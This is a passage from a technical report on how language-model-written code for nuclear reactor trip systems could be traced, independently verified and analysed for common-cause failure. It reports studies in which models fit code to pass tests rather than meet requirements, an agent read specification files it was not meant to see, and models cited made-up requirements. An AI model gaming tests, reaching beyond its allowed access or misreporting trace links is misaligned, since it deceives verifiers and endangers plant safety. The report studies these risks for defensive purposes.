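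Line coverage can miss unrequired code inside a condition. If the model had written `if (r >= H && r <= 50)`, any ordinary trip test would run that line. A tool that records whether each part of a condition has been both true and false would show that `r <= 50` had never been false. It would not find an unrequired function that writes a log entry on every cycle, because every test would run it. To find that function, someone has to trace each line of code back to a requirement. A formal proof can rule out much more unrequired code, but only where the formal specification covers the code's behavior.

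Compilers and other tools can also introduce code that does not trace to any requirement. The task force recommends translating the machine code back into a form engineers can compare with the specification.

### A language model writes a shutdown algorithm

The faults in these examples are realistic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Code Generation of Safety-Critical Software Using LLMs*, had a GPT-based language model write a reactor shutdown algorithm called NucRate. It has a threshold comparator with hysteresis, a one-bit memory with a reset, and a voter that takes four inputs and their quality bits, which mark whether each signal is good. The team tried three ways of prompting the model:

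- a prompt with the overall requirements;
- a prompt with specific requirements for each function;
- an augmented prompt with itemised requirements, general descriptions of features typical of the field, and constraints from coding and safety standards.

| | Overall requirements | Specific requirements | Augmented prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 63 | 116 | 144 |
| Functional completeness | 30% | 80% | 100% |
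| Functional correctness | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Static analysis | 16 style warnings | 4 errors, 15 style warnings | 5 style warnings |
| Coding standard | Not compliant | Not compliant | MISRA-C:2004 |

With only the overall requirements, the model left out the threshold comparator and only partly implemented the memory and the voter's handling of quality bits. With specific requirements, it wrote a comparator with an upper and a lower limit but no hysteresis, and the voter still did not handle the quality bits fully. Only the augmented prompt produced a complete program. Much of the improvement probably came from the engineers, who had by then specified what the model had left out.

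Passing static analysis does not show that a program meets its requirements. A static analyser checks code for suspicious constructions without running it. It found no errors in the program that was 30 percent complete and four in the one that was 80 percent complete. The analyser has no access to the requirements, so it cannot detect that the comparator is missing.

The team also had the model write a cruise control program. The version generated from specific requirements declared two variables, `Kp` and `Ki`, but never used them. Engineers usually give these names to the gains of a standard type of controller, so the model may have started writing one and not finished it. The variables are harmless by themselves, but a backward trace should find unused code like this.

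Liu and colleagues compared the method with SCADE for the same kind of work, and put development time at 1 hour for the language model and 24 hours for SCADE. These times are not directly comparable because, according to the study, the model's code then needs comprehensive verification, whereas with SCADE a correct diagram implies correct code, so engineers concentrate on verifying the diagram. The model produced a little over 100 lines, against more than 1,000 from SCADE, so its code should at least be quicker to read.

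The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that a language model could write such an algorithm. The final program passed tests with boundary values, invalid inputs, random inputs, forced resets and malicious data. But the study did not include a record linking each requirement to code and tests, a search for unintended functions, verification by independent staff, or results from the target computer. A regulator would ask for all of these. The paper also prints only one program for each method, so "100 percent" describes a single program and gives little idea of how often the method would succeed.

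### Newer models and industrial controllers

More recent evidence comes from programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run factory equipment. A PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a repeating cycle, much as the trip processor does. LLM4PLC, an early system from 2024, used a language model to write PLC code, checked the code with a grammar checker, a compiler and a formal verification tool, and returned any errors to the model. It also fine-tuned the model, training it further on relevant examples. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of programs that passed rose from 47 to 72 percent, and that experts' ratings of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Several similar systems followed, including Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC.

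*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested current models and adapted versions of all four systems on 100 tasks, with 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. It ran each program against a simulated plant, where the program's commands moved machines and the machines' new positions changed the sensor readings. Writing programs in a single attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of the easy cases, which involve one basic function, and 84 percent of the medium ones, but only 25 percent of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment.

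The extra checking did not help consistently. The next table gives success rates on the hard tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the model throughout.

| Method | Hard motion control | Hard material handling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| LLM4PLC | 0% | 23.8% |
| Agents4PLC | 0% | 16.4% |
| AutoPLC | 12.5% | 31.2% |
| SemaPLC | 12.5% | 9.8% |

The flux-rate trip is much smaller than the hard tasks, which have dozens of inputs and outputs, so results on the easy and medium tasks are a better guide to it. Those scores are also rising fast. On easy motion control tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 8 percent of cases and the newer GPT-5.5 in 73 percent. Models that can run and correct their own code would probably do better. But even with an 84 percent success rate, about one program in six would be wrong, and a project would have to check every program to find the faulty ones.

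One of the failures shows that a program can be wrong even when its links to requirements are sound. The program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then commands a lift to rise. Each command implements a requirement, and the order is right. But if the gripper closes slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece.

Another failure is more worrying for traceability. Agents4PLC has a model write both the program and the formal properties that the program must satisfy. In one task, the plant had to release a workpiece before the receiver could confirm its arrival. The model got this order backwards, so its code waited for confirmation before releasing the workpiece, and its properties required the same. The program passed its property checks but could never finish the task. A traceability record would still have linked the requirement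 to code, properties and passing results.

### Links a model writes about its own code

A model can also write its trace links after it finishes the code. The task force defines a claim as a statement that people can show to be true or false and agree on, and evidence as facts or data that support a claim. By these definitions, the comment "REQ-12: trip with hysteresis" is a claim. It would be evidence that the code meets the requirement only if the model were less likely to write it above faulty code than above correct code.

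Suppose an assessor thinks the code has a nine in ten chance of being right, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the model is equally likely to write a traceability comment whether the code is right or wrong, the comment leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Suppose the assessor then runs a test that right code always passes and wrong code passes one time in twenty. A pass multiplies the odds by 20, raising them to 180 to 1.

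Developers could also ask the model to explain each link, but a fluent explanation may accompany a wrong judgement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met a stated requirement. On one set of problems, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26 percent of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 59 percent when it also had to explain its answer, and 73 percent when it had to propose a fix as well. Across all five models, 14 percent of the explanations for wrong rejections relied mainly on a requirement the model had made up. GPT-4o rarely accepted a faulty program, but other models did so more often. These older models were judging programs from existing benchmarks, so the results may not apply to a current model explaining its own work.

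Another approach is to make the model cite a requirement on every line as it writes. Panda (2026), in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, tried this with two models on 70 programming tasks. A simple program then flagged any cited requirement number that was not in the specification. To test the program, Panda planted extras in the code, such as functions that nobody had asked for. The program caught 86 percent of them in one model's code and 88 percent in the other's, and raised no false alarms in 210 checks of unaltered code. The functional tests had caught none of the planted extras.

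However, most of the planted extras cited made-up requirement numbers, which the program looks for. It missed the extras that had no citation. Panda did not test extras that cite a real requirement. The program would miss the spike filter, for example, because it cites REQ-12. A model that adds something plausible seems more likely to cite a real requirement for it than to invent a number.

Language models can also recover missing links between requirements and existing code. *R2Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model matches requirements with code and then checks its own links for consistency. This could be a good way to find the code for a given requirement in a large program. The self-check may catch a careless link, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the model repeats when it checks.

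### How a checker can turn a link into evidence

For REQ-12, a checker who did not write the code could proceed as follows:

1. Run a program that confirms that every cited requirement exists in the approved specification, and that every requirement has links to code and tests.
2. Work out the expected outputs from REQ-12 before looking at the code or the model's links.
3. Run the tests and confirm that they execute the linked lines.
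4. Break the linked lines on purpose, for example by swapping in the version without hysteresis, and confirm that a test for REQ-12 fails.
5. Strip out the model's comments, read each line and name the requirement it serves. Then compare the answers with the model's links and investigate every difference.

If no test fails in Step 4, either the tests do not check hysteresis or the linked lines do not provide it. In Step 5, the checker removes the comments because a tired reader may accept a phrase such as "reject noise spikes" as the reason for a line. The comments go back in afterwards because the common position requires them wherever people will inspect the code.

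Once the checker has done this, the checker's own results are the evidence, so it hardly matters who wrote the links. The model's links still save time because the checker can use them to find where to look.

### Human developers also write links late

Human developers often write traceability links long after the code, sometimes just before an audit. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that projects usually keep these links in separate documents, where they go out of date unnoticed as the requirements, code and tests change. It may therefore seem unfair to distrust a model's links.

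A trace link added after the code is written is only a claim, whoever adds it, so a project should check an engineer's late links in the same way as a model's. An engineer may remember why a line is there, but may also reconstruct the wrong reason.

An engineer who cannot find any code for a requirement tends to leave its entry in the traceability table blank, which alerts reviewers that the requirement may not have been implemented. A model asked to complete the table may fill in every entry, even where no matching code exists. A team could test for this by adding a few invented requirements to the list and counting how many the model links to code.

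Generated code does have one advantage for traceability, because a project can easily create the links before the code is written. It can give the model one requirement at a time and save each prompt. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a similar system built by Amazon Web Services and the car parts supplier AUMOVIO. AUMOVIO's engineers already cite requirement numbers in the comments above each function. The system looks up those numbers in the company's requirements database and adds the full text to the model's prompt. The saved prompt shows which requirements the model received, so nobody has to reconstruct this later, but it does not show that the model followed them.

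When a tool generates code, the common position applies its rules on code comments to the tool's inputs. These rules call for enough explanation for an independent review, a history of changes and the names of the designers. If a regulator treats the model as a tool, the project may have to maintain its prompts to that standard.

*ReqToCode* proposes keeping links current by making each requirement a named element in the programming language, which both the code and the tests refer to. If the requirement changes or disappears, the build first gives warnings and eventually fails. This would stop a link to REQ-12 from going out of date unnoticed. The method would not distinguish between the two versions of the hysteresis code, because both would refer to the same element.

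### Coding rules and the automotive studies

Several studies have measured whether generated code follows coding rules, which is easier to check than whether it meets its requirements. The best-known rules come from MISRA, which began in the car industry and publishes guidelines for avoiding risky or ambiguous features of C and C++. The task force requires rules of this kind for safety systems.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots to write C++ code that calculates checksums (used to detect corrupted data) and complies fully with MISRA C++. None of the code complied. A static analyser found between 13 violations (DeepSeek) and 67 (Meta AI) in programs of 52 to 69 lines, and DeepSeek's program did not compile. The counts can make code look worse than it is, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of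 test data. All five chatbots could correct a violation when Umer pointed it out. They used models from the GPT-4o generation, and a project would run an analyser on its code anyway, so MISRA violations are probably one of the easier problems to fix.

The chatbots in that experiment were asked for "popular" checksum algorithms, and no two chose the same set. Anyone could have linked all five programs to the same requirement, even though the programs do different things. Even an accurate link to a vague requirement therefore provides very little information about what the code does.

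A system can also return errors from analysers and tests to the model so that it can correct its code. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, built such a system for adaptive cruise control in C++. The model revises the code until it compiles and passes a style analyser and unit tests, and the code then runs in a driving simulator. The system does not tell the model exactly which tests failed, because the model might then write code that fits only those tests. For example, if the feedback showed that a reading of 9 after a reading of 10 should give "trip", the model could add a special case for those two numbers. Kirchner and Knoll call code that passes every stage a "safe state", but such code could still contain an extra that no test triggers.

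The AUMOVIO study shows that a good score on coding rules can be misleading. Zinovyeva and colleagues compared generated functions with the company's production code on 822 examples, using simple programs that search for patterns based on automotive standards. In C, the best model averaged 1.22 violations per function, against 2.45 for the human code. In C++, the human code did better, with 0.84 against 1.25. The researchers did not test whether any function met its requirement. Nine developers tried the system on their own projects for two weeks, and only one said its code always conformed to the rules.

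The researchers do not think the generated C code was really better. The models checked every pointer and every limit inside each function, which the pattern checkers scored favourably. AUMOVIO's engineers often left out a check because they knew another part of the program had already made it. Repeated checks take up memory and make the timing harder to analyse. In the flux-rate trip, each would also add a branch that the project had to trace to a requirement, test or remove.

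## Independent verification when models write, test and review

A trace link counts as evidence only after someone who did not write the code has checked it. If a model wrote the code, the checker could be the same model, in the same session or a new one, another company's model, or people. Regulators wrote their independence rules with people in mind, so it is not obvious which of these options would satisfy the rules.

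### What independence means

IEEE 1012, the American standard for verification and validation, divides independence into three parts:

- *Technical independence:* the verifiers took no part in the development and work out for themselves what the system has to do. They use their own analysis and test tools, or check any tool they share with the developers.
- *Managerial independence:* the verifiers answer to a different organisation from the developers. They choose what to examine and how, and can report findings without the developers' approval.
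- *Financial independence:* the developers do not control the verifiers' budget, so they cannot end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software does not use these labels, but its rules address many of the same points. For a safety system, people independent of the design team must plan and carry out the verification. Both teams must record in writing any contact between them that could significantly affect the results. The project must also document each expected test result and how it was derived.

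Validation tests the complete system on its real hardware. The validators must be independent of the people who wrote the requirements as well as those who wrote the software, and they must review the specification for errors and omissions. The task force warns that a design team's influence on validation could lead to unsuitable tests or misinterpreted results, and so to a common-cause failure. It also wants the validators to know the system well, which is presumably why it requires the teams to record their contact with each other rather than forbidding it.

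Independent assessment is a separate review from outside the project. Under chapter 1.10 of the common position, the assessors must be competent, organisationally independent of the suppliers, and outside the chain that develops, buys and produces the system. They examine the final version of the software and the process, people, tools and documents behind it. An engineer in the supplier's verification department can therefore be an independent verifier but not an independent assessor.

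Clause 1.10.3.8 requires the assessors to use different tools and techniques, where practicable, from those used in the development and the safety demonstration. If they must use similar ones, they have to justify this in their plan and, if possible, vary how they apply them. If the developers write code with one language model and the verifiers review it with another, an assessor who also wants to use a model would need a third, or a justification for reusing one of the first two. If the assessor reused a model, rewording the prompt would probably not be enough variation.

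Managerial and financial independence depend on who writes the prompt, decides when to rerun it, pays for the review and sees the findings, and very little on which model the project uses. If the developers run a review with another company's model and pass on only the findings they agree with, the review has no managerial independence. If a separate verification team runs it, the review can have both managerial and financial independence. Since the rule refers to personnel, an engineer on that team would still have to answer for the result, and the model would be that engineer's tool. Technical independence is harder because it concerns how the checker understands the problem.

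### How a misreading passes from code into tests

Suppose the specification for the flux-rate trip requires each channel to flag an "invalid signal" but does not define the term. The plant's engineers know that a working detector always registers some neutrons, so they take a reading of exactly zero to mean that the detector has lost power. A model might assume that only readings outside the detector's range are invalid:

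```c
/* invalid signal: reading outside the physical range */
invalid = (reading < 0 || reading > MAX_READING);
```

The same model might then write four tests:

| Reading | Expected flag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Invalid | Pass |
| 0 | Valid | Pass |
| `MAX_READING` | Valid | Pass |
| `MAX_READING` + 1 | Invalid | Pass |

These tests contain the same mistake about zero as the code, even though they cover both sides of each limit and run every line. The 81 voter tests would pass too, because they start from flags that somebody has already set. If three detectors then lost power, the voter would still count four valid channels and require two trip votes. Only one detector could still produce a vote, so the reactor would not trip.

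The test for zero also makes the fault harder to remove. If an engineer later corrects the code, this test will fail, and a colleague may conclude that the correction was wrong.

The next table sets out how much independence each arrangement offers, and which assumptions could survive the check.

| Who checks | Technical independence | Managerial and financial independence | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
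| The same model, in the same conversation | None | None, if the developers run it | Anything the model assumed while coding |
| A fresh session of the same model | Little | Possible, if a separate team runs it | Anything the model usually assumes |
| Another company's model | Partial | Possible, if a separate team runs it | Assumptions common to both models, and gaps in the specification |
| People outside the design team | Good, if they start from the requirements | Good, with a separate manager and budget | Gaps in the specification, and ideas picked up from the code |

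### One model writes the code and the tests

A model that tests its own code in the same conversation can see the code while it decides what results to expect. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write programs for three sets of Python tasks and kept faulty programs that failed no more than half of the reference tests. Tests that the same model then wrote in the same conversation caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written in a new session from the task description alone.

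Both sets of tests ran more than 95 percent of the lines, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The 25 percent is low partly because the researchers excluded the easiest faults and because several of the models were small, such as GPT-5-mini. A current model would probably catch more.

Tests like the one for a zero reading can also persist through later changes to the code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put artificial faults into 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects and had a model write tests from the altered code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, while only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed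 it. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the fault.

The method made this result likely, because the model had to revise each test until it passed on the given code. But many test generators work this way, and so does a developer who asks a model to "write some tests and make sure they pass".

Tests based on a specification do much better, even when related models write the code and the tests. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for small programs by Claude models. The tests caught the following numbers of bugs:

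- 2 of 30 when the model planned its tests but had no specification;
- 27 of 30 when it had the specification as a paragraph;
- 30 of 30 when it had the specification as a list and wrote one test for each rule.

The model worked out its expected results without looking at the code. Stating in the trip specification that a zero reading is invalid might therefore help more than hiring a second reviewer. However, most of these bugs were missing checks for cases that the specification listed. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), generated tests caught at most about 30 percent of faults, even with a specification and inputs known to trigger them. A specification helps most when the code omits a check for a case it lists, and less with ordinary logic errors.

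Under the task force's rule on expected results, the record of the method should show whether someone obtained an expected result by running the code or by asking a model that had read it. A verifier could then reject the test for that reason, even if it passed.

### A fresh session reviews the code

A fresh session has no memory of the conversation that produced the code, so the decisions made there don't bias its review. But it uses the same model, which is likely to interpret "invalid signal" in the same way, so the review is only partly independent.

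*Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that fresh sessions reviewed better than the original session. Its author, Song, later reanalysed the data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). The data covered 30 items written by a Claude model, a mix of programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. On average, the original session found 28 percent of the errors and fresh sessions found 27 percent. After Song excluded a run of doubtful origin, overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Asking the original session for another review made the results worse. Only ten of the items were programs, and a simple program matched findings to the planted errors, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

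A model can still correct some of its own mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming contest problems, then had each review the drafts without running them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6 to 84.5 percent. When Claude Opus 4.7 did the same, the share stayed at 91.4 percent, because it fixed three programs and broke three others. Contest problems state precisely what the program must do, so the reviews mostly tested for slips in the code, such as typing ">" instead of "≥", and the results show little about misread requirements.

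The information given to a session seems to matter more than whether the session is new. Konstantinou and colleagues also gave fresh sessions the faulty code, with or without the task description. Adding the description hardly improved the tests, apparently because the models relied on the code once they had it. A fresh session is therefore most useful for working out expected results from the requirements before it is given the code.

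### Another company's model reviews the code

A second model may catch errors that the first misses. In Song's experiment, two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 and missed 65. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

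Review by a different model can also make code worse. On the contest problems, Xiang and colleagues found that Claude's review raised the share of correct GPT-5.5 programs from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. But GPT-5.5's review lowered the share of correct Claude programs from 91.4 to 82.8 percent, because it fixed three programs and broke 13. The reviewing model had to return a finished program, so any mistakes it made ended up in the code. The task force recommends that a verification team only report anomalies and not suggest design changes. If a project applied this to a reviewing model, a false alarm would waste an engineer's time but could not by itself break a correct voter.

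*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports the closest parallel to the zero reading. Zietsman planted a violation of an industry rule in each of five short functions and had four models review each function five times, without telling them the rule. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Only Google's Gemini flagged the swap, and it did so in all five of its reviews. Claude described the swapped values as correct in all five of its own. Another function broke a medical coding rule, and none of the 20 reviews caught it.

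Tests that stated the rules caught every violation, although their author already knew what to look for. Zietsman calls the results directional, and five functions is a very small sample. The medical rule was public, but a plant's own convention for a zero reading may not be in any company's training data, so switching to another company's model may not help.

Adding more reviewers does not necessarily solve this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, including some told to look for reasons to disagree, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single experiment showed that the flaw did not exist. Models from different companies make some of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers.

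*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that coding agents can replace human inspection. It proposes requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree before a change goes ahead. It accepts that a model may miss the kinds of security flaw it tends to write, and suggests specialised security models as reviewers. This might work for well-known types of flaw. For the trip function, somebody would first have to give the specialised model the plant's convention, and could put it in the specification instead.

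Results on ordinary software are mixed. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), review agents built on two GPT-5 models found 46 and 49 percent of high-severity defects. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested review by another company's model on 12 software issues. In 40 completed attempts, four programs passed the hidden tests before the review, and the same four passed afterwards. Stronger models released since then will miss fewer coding errors, but they will not necessarily have more information about unwritten conventions.

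### People review the code

A separate human team can have all three kinds of independence and still approve faulty code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers reviewed short functions, each with an assertion written by a model. An assertion is a statement that should be true whenever the function finishes. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions correctly, but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases.

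Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall, and poor comments made the programmers more confident. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the models' age matters less here because the experiment tested the readers. The test that expects a zero reading to be valid is similar to these assertions. A programmer who sees it beside matching code and a plausible comment has little reason to object, while an instrument engineer who had already listed the kinds of invalid signal would notice the conflict. The participants were general programmers, not nuclear verifiers, so a trained team might do better, but assuming so without testing them would be risky.

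Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may not make them much more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some parts as generated by a model. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60 percent longer for the more complex parts, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The study did not measure how many defects they found.

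Starting with an AI-written review can also distract reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which such reviews led expert developers to find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. A verification team could avoid this by finishing its own review before reading the model's.

The model's review could still be worth reading. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10 percent of the human reviewers' suggestions and raised many issues they had not mentioned. People and models evidently flag different issues, though some of the issues ChatGPT added may not have been real problems.

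Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the model that wrote some code is badly placed to decide whether the code needs checking. Their system for AUMOVIO therefore lets developers run the checking tool themselves, and in the pilot they used it more than any other tool. Because this leaves the decision to the developers, a separate team would also have to run the tool for nuclear verification.

### Code that only satisfies the tests

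Researchers have found that language models sometimes write code that passes its tests without doing what the tests were meant to check. Verification assumes honest mistakes, which are not chosen to suit the tests. If an engineer forgets to handle a reading of zero, for example, a well-chosen set of tests has a fair chance of exposing the mistake. But when a model has fitted its code to the tests, a pass gives much less information about how the code handles other inputs.

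The project therefore has to keep the verification tests away from the model and the verifiers separate from the design team. Coding agents can open files. In Zietsman's experiment, the Gemini program read the specification files on the researcher's computer before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat the run with its file access blocked. A nuclear project could store its verification tests where the coding agent cannot read them. It would also need to write some new tests after each correction, because the developers may have shown the model the tests its code failed.

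A shared folder is also a form of contact between the two teams. If the coding agent can read the verifiers' files, the project would arguably have to record that access under the task force's rule on communications.

### Human teams also share assumptions

Supporters of AI review can point out that human teams are not fully independent either. Two engineers who took the same courses and read the same specification may both assume that "invalid" means "out of range". The common position requires a separate, qualified team, but it does not require a project to prove that its verifiers make different mistakes from its designers. A regulator who demanded statistical proof that two models fail independently would hold models to a higher standard than people.

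This is a good objection to that demand, but it does not justify the weaker arrangements. When one model writes and tests the code, it does two jobs that the common position would not let one engineer do. Using a fresh session of the same model for testing is only slightly different. The objection is much stronger when a separate verification team uses another company's model and takes responsibility for the results, because this closely resembles what regulators already accept.

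People have advantages that a model reviewing a file may lack. An engineer who is unsure about a zero reading can call the plant's instrument department, or may remember a detector that failed. A project could give a model a way to send questions to a person, but the model would also have to identify when a question was needed.

However, it is easier to measure how well a model reviews code. A project could plant known faults, including misread requirements, in copies of the trip code and run the model on them hundreds of times. For a fair comparison, the human verifiers could review some of the same copies. If the model and the verifiers each caught faults that the other missed, the project would have a good reason to use both. But this test would not reveal a misunderstanding shared by whoever planted the faults, so the validators would still need to check the specification with people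 who know the plant.

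## Common-cause failure when one model writes many systems

A project has to plan for a fault that everyone missed, however carefully it verifies generated code. Redundant channels do not protect against such a fault if they all run the same program. The plant then depends on its other layers of protection, and a model may have written the code for some of those too.

### Four channels with the same wrong branch

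Suppose the specification for the flux-rate trip requires a channel to mark its signal invalid when a reading is above the detector's range. A model writes this:

```c
/* invalid signal: keep the last good rate */
if (reading > MAX_READING) r = last_r;
else                       r = rate(reading);
```

The first branch keeps the old rate but never sets the invalid flag. If one detector short-circuits and reads far too high, its channel goes on reporting a valid "no trip". The other three channels still work and can trip the reactor, so the fault does no harm and may go unnoticed for years.

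Then a control rod shoots out of the core, and the flux rises so fast that all four readings pass the top of the range between one cycle and the next. The accident that makes a trip necessary therefore also triggers the fault in every channel. Each channel keeps its last rate, perhaps 2 percent per second, and reports "no trip". If the channels had set their flags, the voter would have tripped the reactor at once.

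In the earlier example, random failures defeat the trip about four times in a million. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the code contains a fault that this accident triggers. The trip then fails about once in a thousand accidents, some 250 times as often. Adding four more channels would make random failures less likely to defeat the trip, but it would not change the one-in-a-thousand chance of a code fault.

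The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's staff in reviewing common-cause failure analyses, lists identical copies of software and identical requirements as sources of vulnerability. Four teams could write the channel separately and still produce the same fault if the specification omitted the flag.

### How the analysis works

The NRC calls the analysis a defence-in-depth and diversity assessment. For the flux-rate trip, it could go as follows.

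1. List the layers of defence. The control system holds the power steady in normal operation, the protection system contains the trip, and a backup system can shut the reactor down if the protection system does not. The operators also have manual controls.
2. Divide each layer into blocks. A block is a piece of equipment or software whose internal failures should not spread beyond it. It can be a whole computer or a subroutine such as the voter.
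3. Find what the layers share, such as a subroutine, a network, a power supply or a display.
4. Assume that a block fails everywhere it is used, without asking what the fault is.
5. Take each accident in the plant's safety analysis and work out what happens with that block failed.
6. Check whether some other means keeps the consequences within limits, and show that the same fault is unlikely to disable it.

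In Step 4, the analyst must consider software that acts when it should not, as well as software that fails to act. A false trip is usually obvious, but the NRC warns that if emergency cooling starts in only one division while the display indicates success, operators may take longer to understand and correct the problem than if cooling had not started at all.

The calculations in Step 5 can assume realistic plant conditions instead of the worst ones because the NRC has treated digital common-cause failures as "beyond design-basis" events since 1993, meaning possible but too unlikely to require fully conservative analysis. If the failure coincides with a disturbance that operators expect during the plant's life, the dose from any radiation release must not exceed 10 percent of the guideline dose, and the reactor's coolant boundary must hold. For a rarer accident, the dose may reach the full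 guideline dose, but the coolant boundary and the containment must hold.

If the backup trips the reactor on high coolant pressure, the analyst would calculate whether this trip comes soon enough after a control rod is ejected from the core. No operator could react in time to that accident, so the analysis could not rely on the manual shutdown button. It might rely on the button for a slower rise in power if the operators have trained for it and their displays still work. The button's signal must also join the circuit after the failed computer, because it is useless if it passes through the faulty voter.

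### American policy since 2023

The concern is older than digital protection systems. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures that could affect several channels together. The policy for digital systems dates from 1993. In August 2022 the NRC's staff asked the commission to allow more use of risk calculations, and in May 2023 the commission agreed, with some edits. The policy now has four points, which revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 put into practice in May 2024:

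1. The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the system's importance to risk justifies.
2. The applicant must analyse each assumed common-cause failure with realistic calculations, a risk-informed approach or both.
3. The applicant must show that measures can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that it is not significant to risk. If it is significant and no other measure is adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of protection. This can be automatic or manual, and need not be a safety system if its quality is good enough.
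4. The control room must have independent and diverse displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes another approach that is equally safe.

The main change lets an applicant use a risk calculation to argue against installing an automatic backup. The simplest version assumes that the common-cause failure is certain. Suppose accidents that need the flux-rate trip happen once in 10,000 years, an existing pressure trip fails one time in 200, and the core is damaged whenever both fail. The assumed software fault then adds 1/10,000 × 1/200, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, to the yearly frequency of core damage. This is below 10⁻⁶ a year, the limit for treating the fault as not significant. A separate limit of 10⁻⁷ a year applies to large, early releases of radiation. If the increases are below both limits, and the application also satisfies the NRC's other principles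 for risk-informed decisions, such as keeping adequate safety margins, ordinary design and verification are enough to deal with the fault.

The Branch Technical Position is guidance for reviewers, and applicants may depart from it if they explain how they meet the regulations. The pending change to IEEE 603 would add a requirement to the regulations themselves. According to the NRC, the 2018 edition's one binding sentence on common-cause failure would require the design and development of a safety system to address any such failure that could degrade or defeat its function. Because that sentence includes development, it would seem to cover a language model that several suppliers used.

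Other reforms could affect who checks the analysis. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets a plant make some changes without prior NRC approval. In November 2026 the NRC published draft guidance that would remove wording that seemed to bar plants from replacing a reactor protection system this way, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Comments are due by about 20 December. Under the revised guidance, a plant could install new trip software without the NRC first reviewing the common-cause failure analysis, provided the replacement still met the regulation's conditions.

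The draft also makes clear that an existing "qualitative assessment" method is meant for software common-cause failure. The method relies on the system's design features, the quality of the development process and operating experience. Branch Technical Position 7-19 accepts it as sufficient only for systems of lower safety significance, which excludes reactor trip systems. It is unclear how a plant would apply the two documents together when replacing its protection software.

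In July 2026, the NRC proposed a licensing overhaul that would define beyond-design-basis events in the regulations and let plants use risk calculations when deciding whether a change needs approval, Power Magazine reports. Applicants could also justify departures from the NRC's General Design Criteria without requesting a separate exemption. One of those criteria requires designers to use diversity in protection systems "to the extent practical". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

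### The international standard

Outside the United States, the main standard on common-cause failure is IEC 62340 (2007), which covers instrumentation and control systems important to safety. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software summarises the standard's software requirements as covering robustness, tolerance of assumed latent errors, maintenance and security. Much like the American policy, the standard therefore assumes that some errors will survive verification and that the design has to cope with them.

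The task force's example requirements for pre-existing software include an analysis of the risk and consequences of software common-cause failure, along with countermeasures. This requirement covers both safety systems and safety related systems, so a project could not avoid the analysis by reclassifying its software from safety to safety related.

### How a model can become the shared cause

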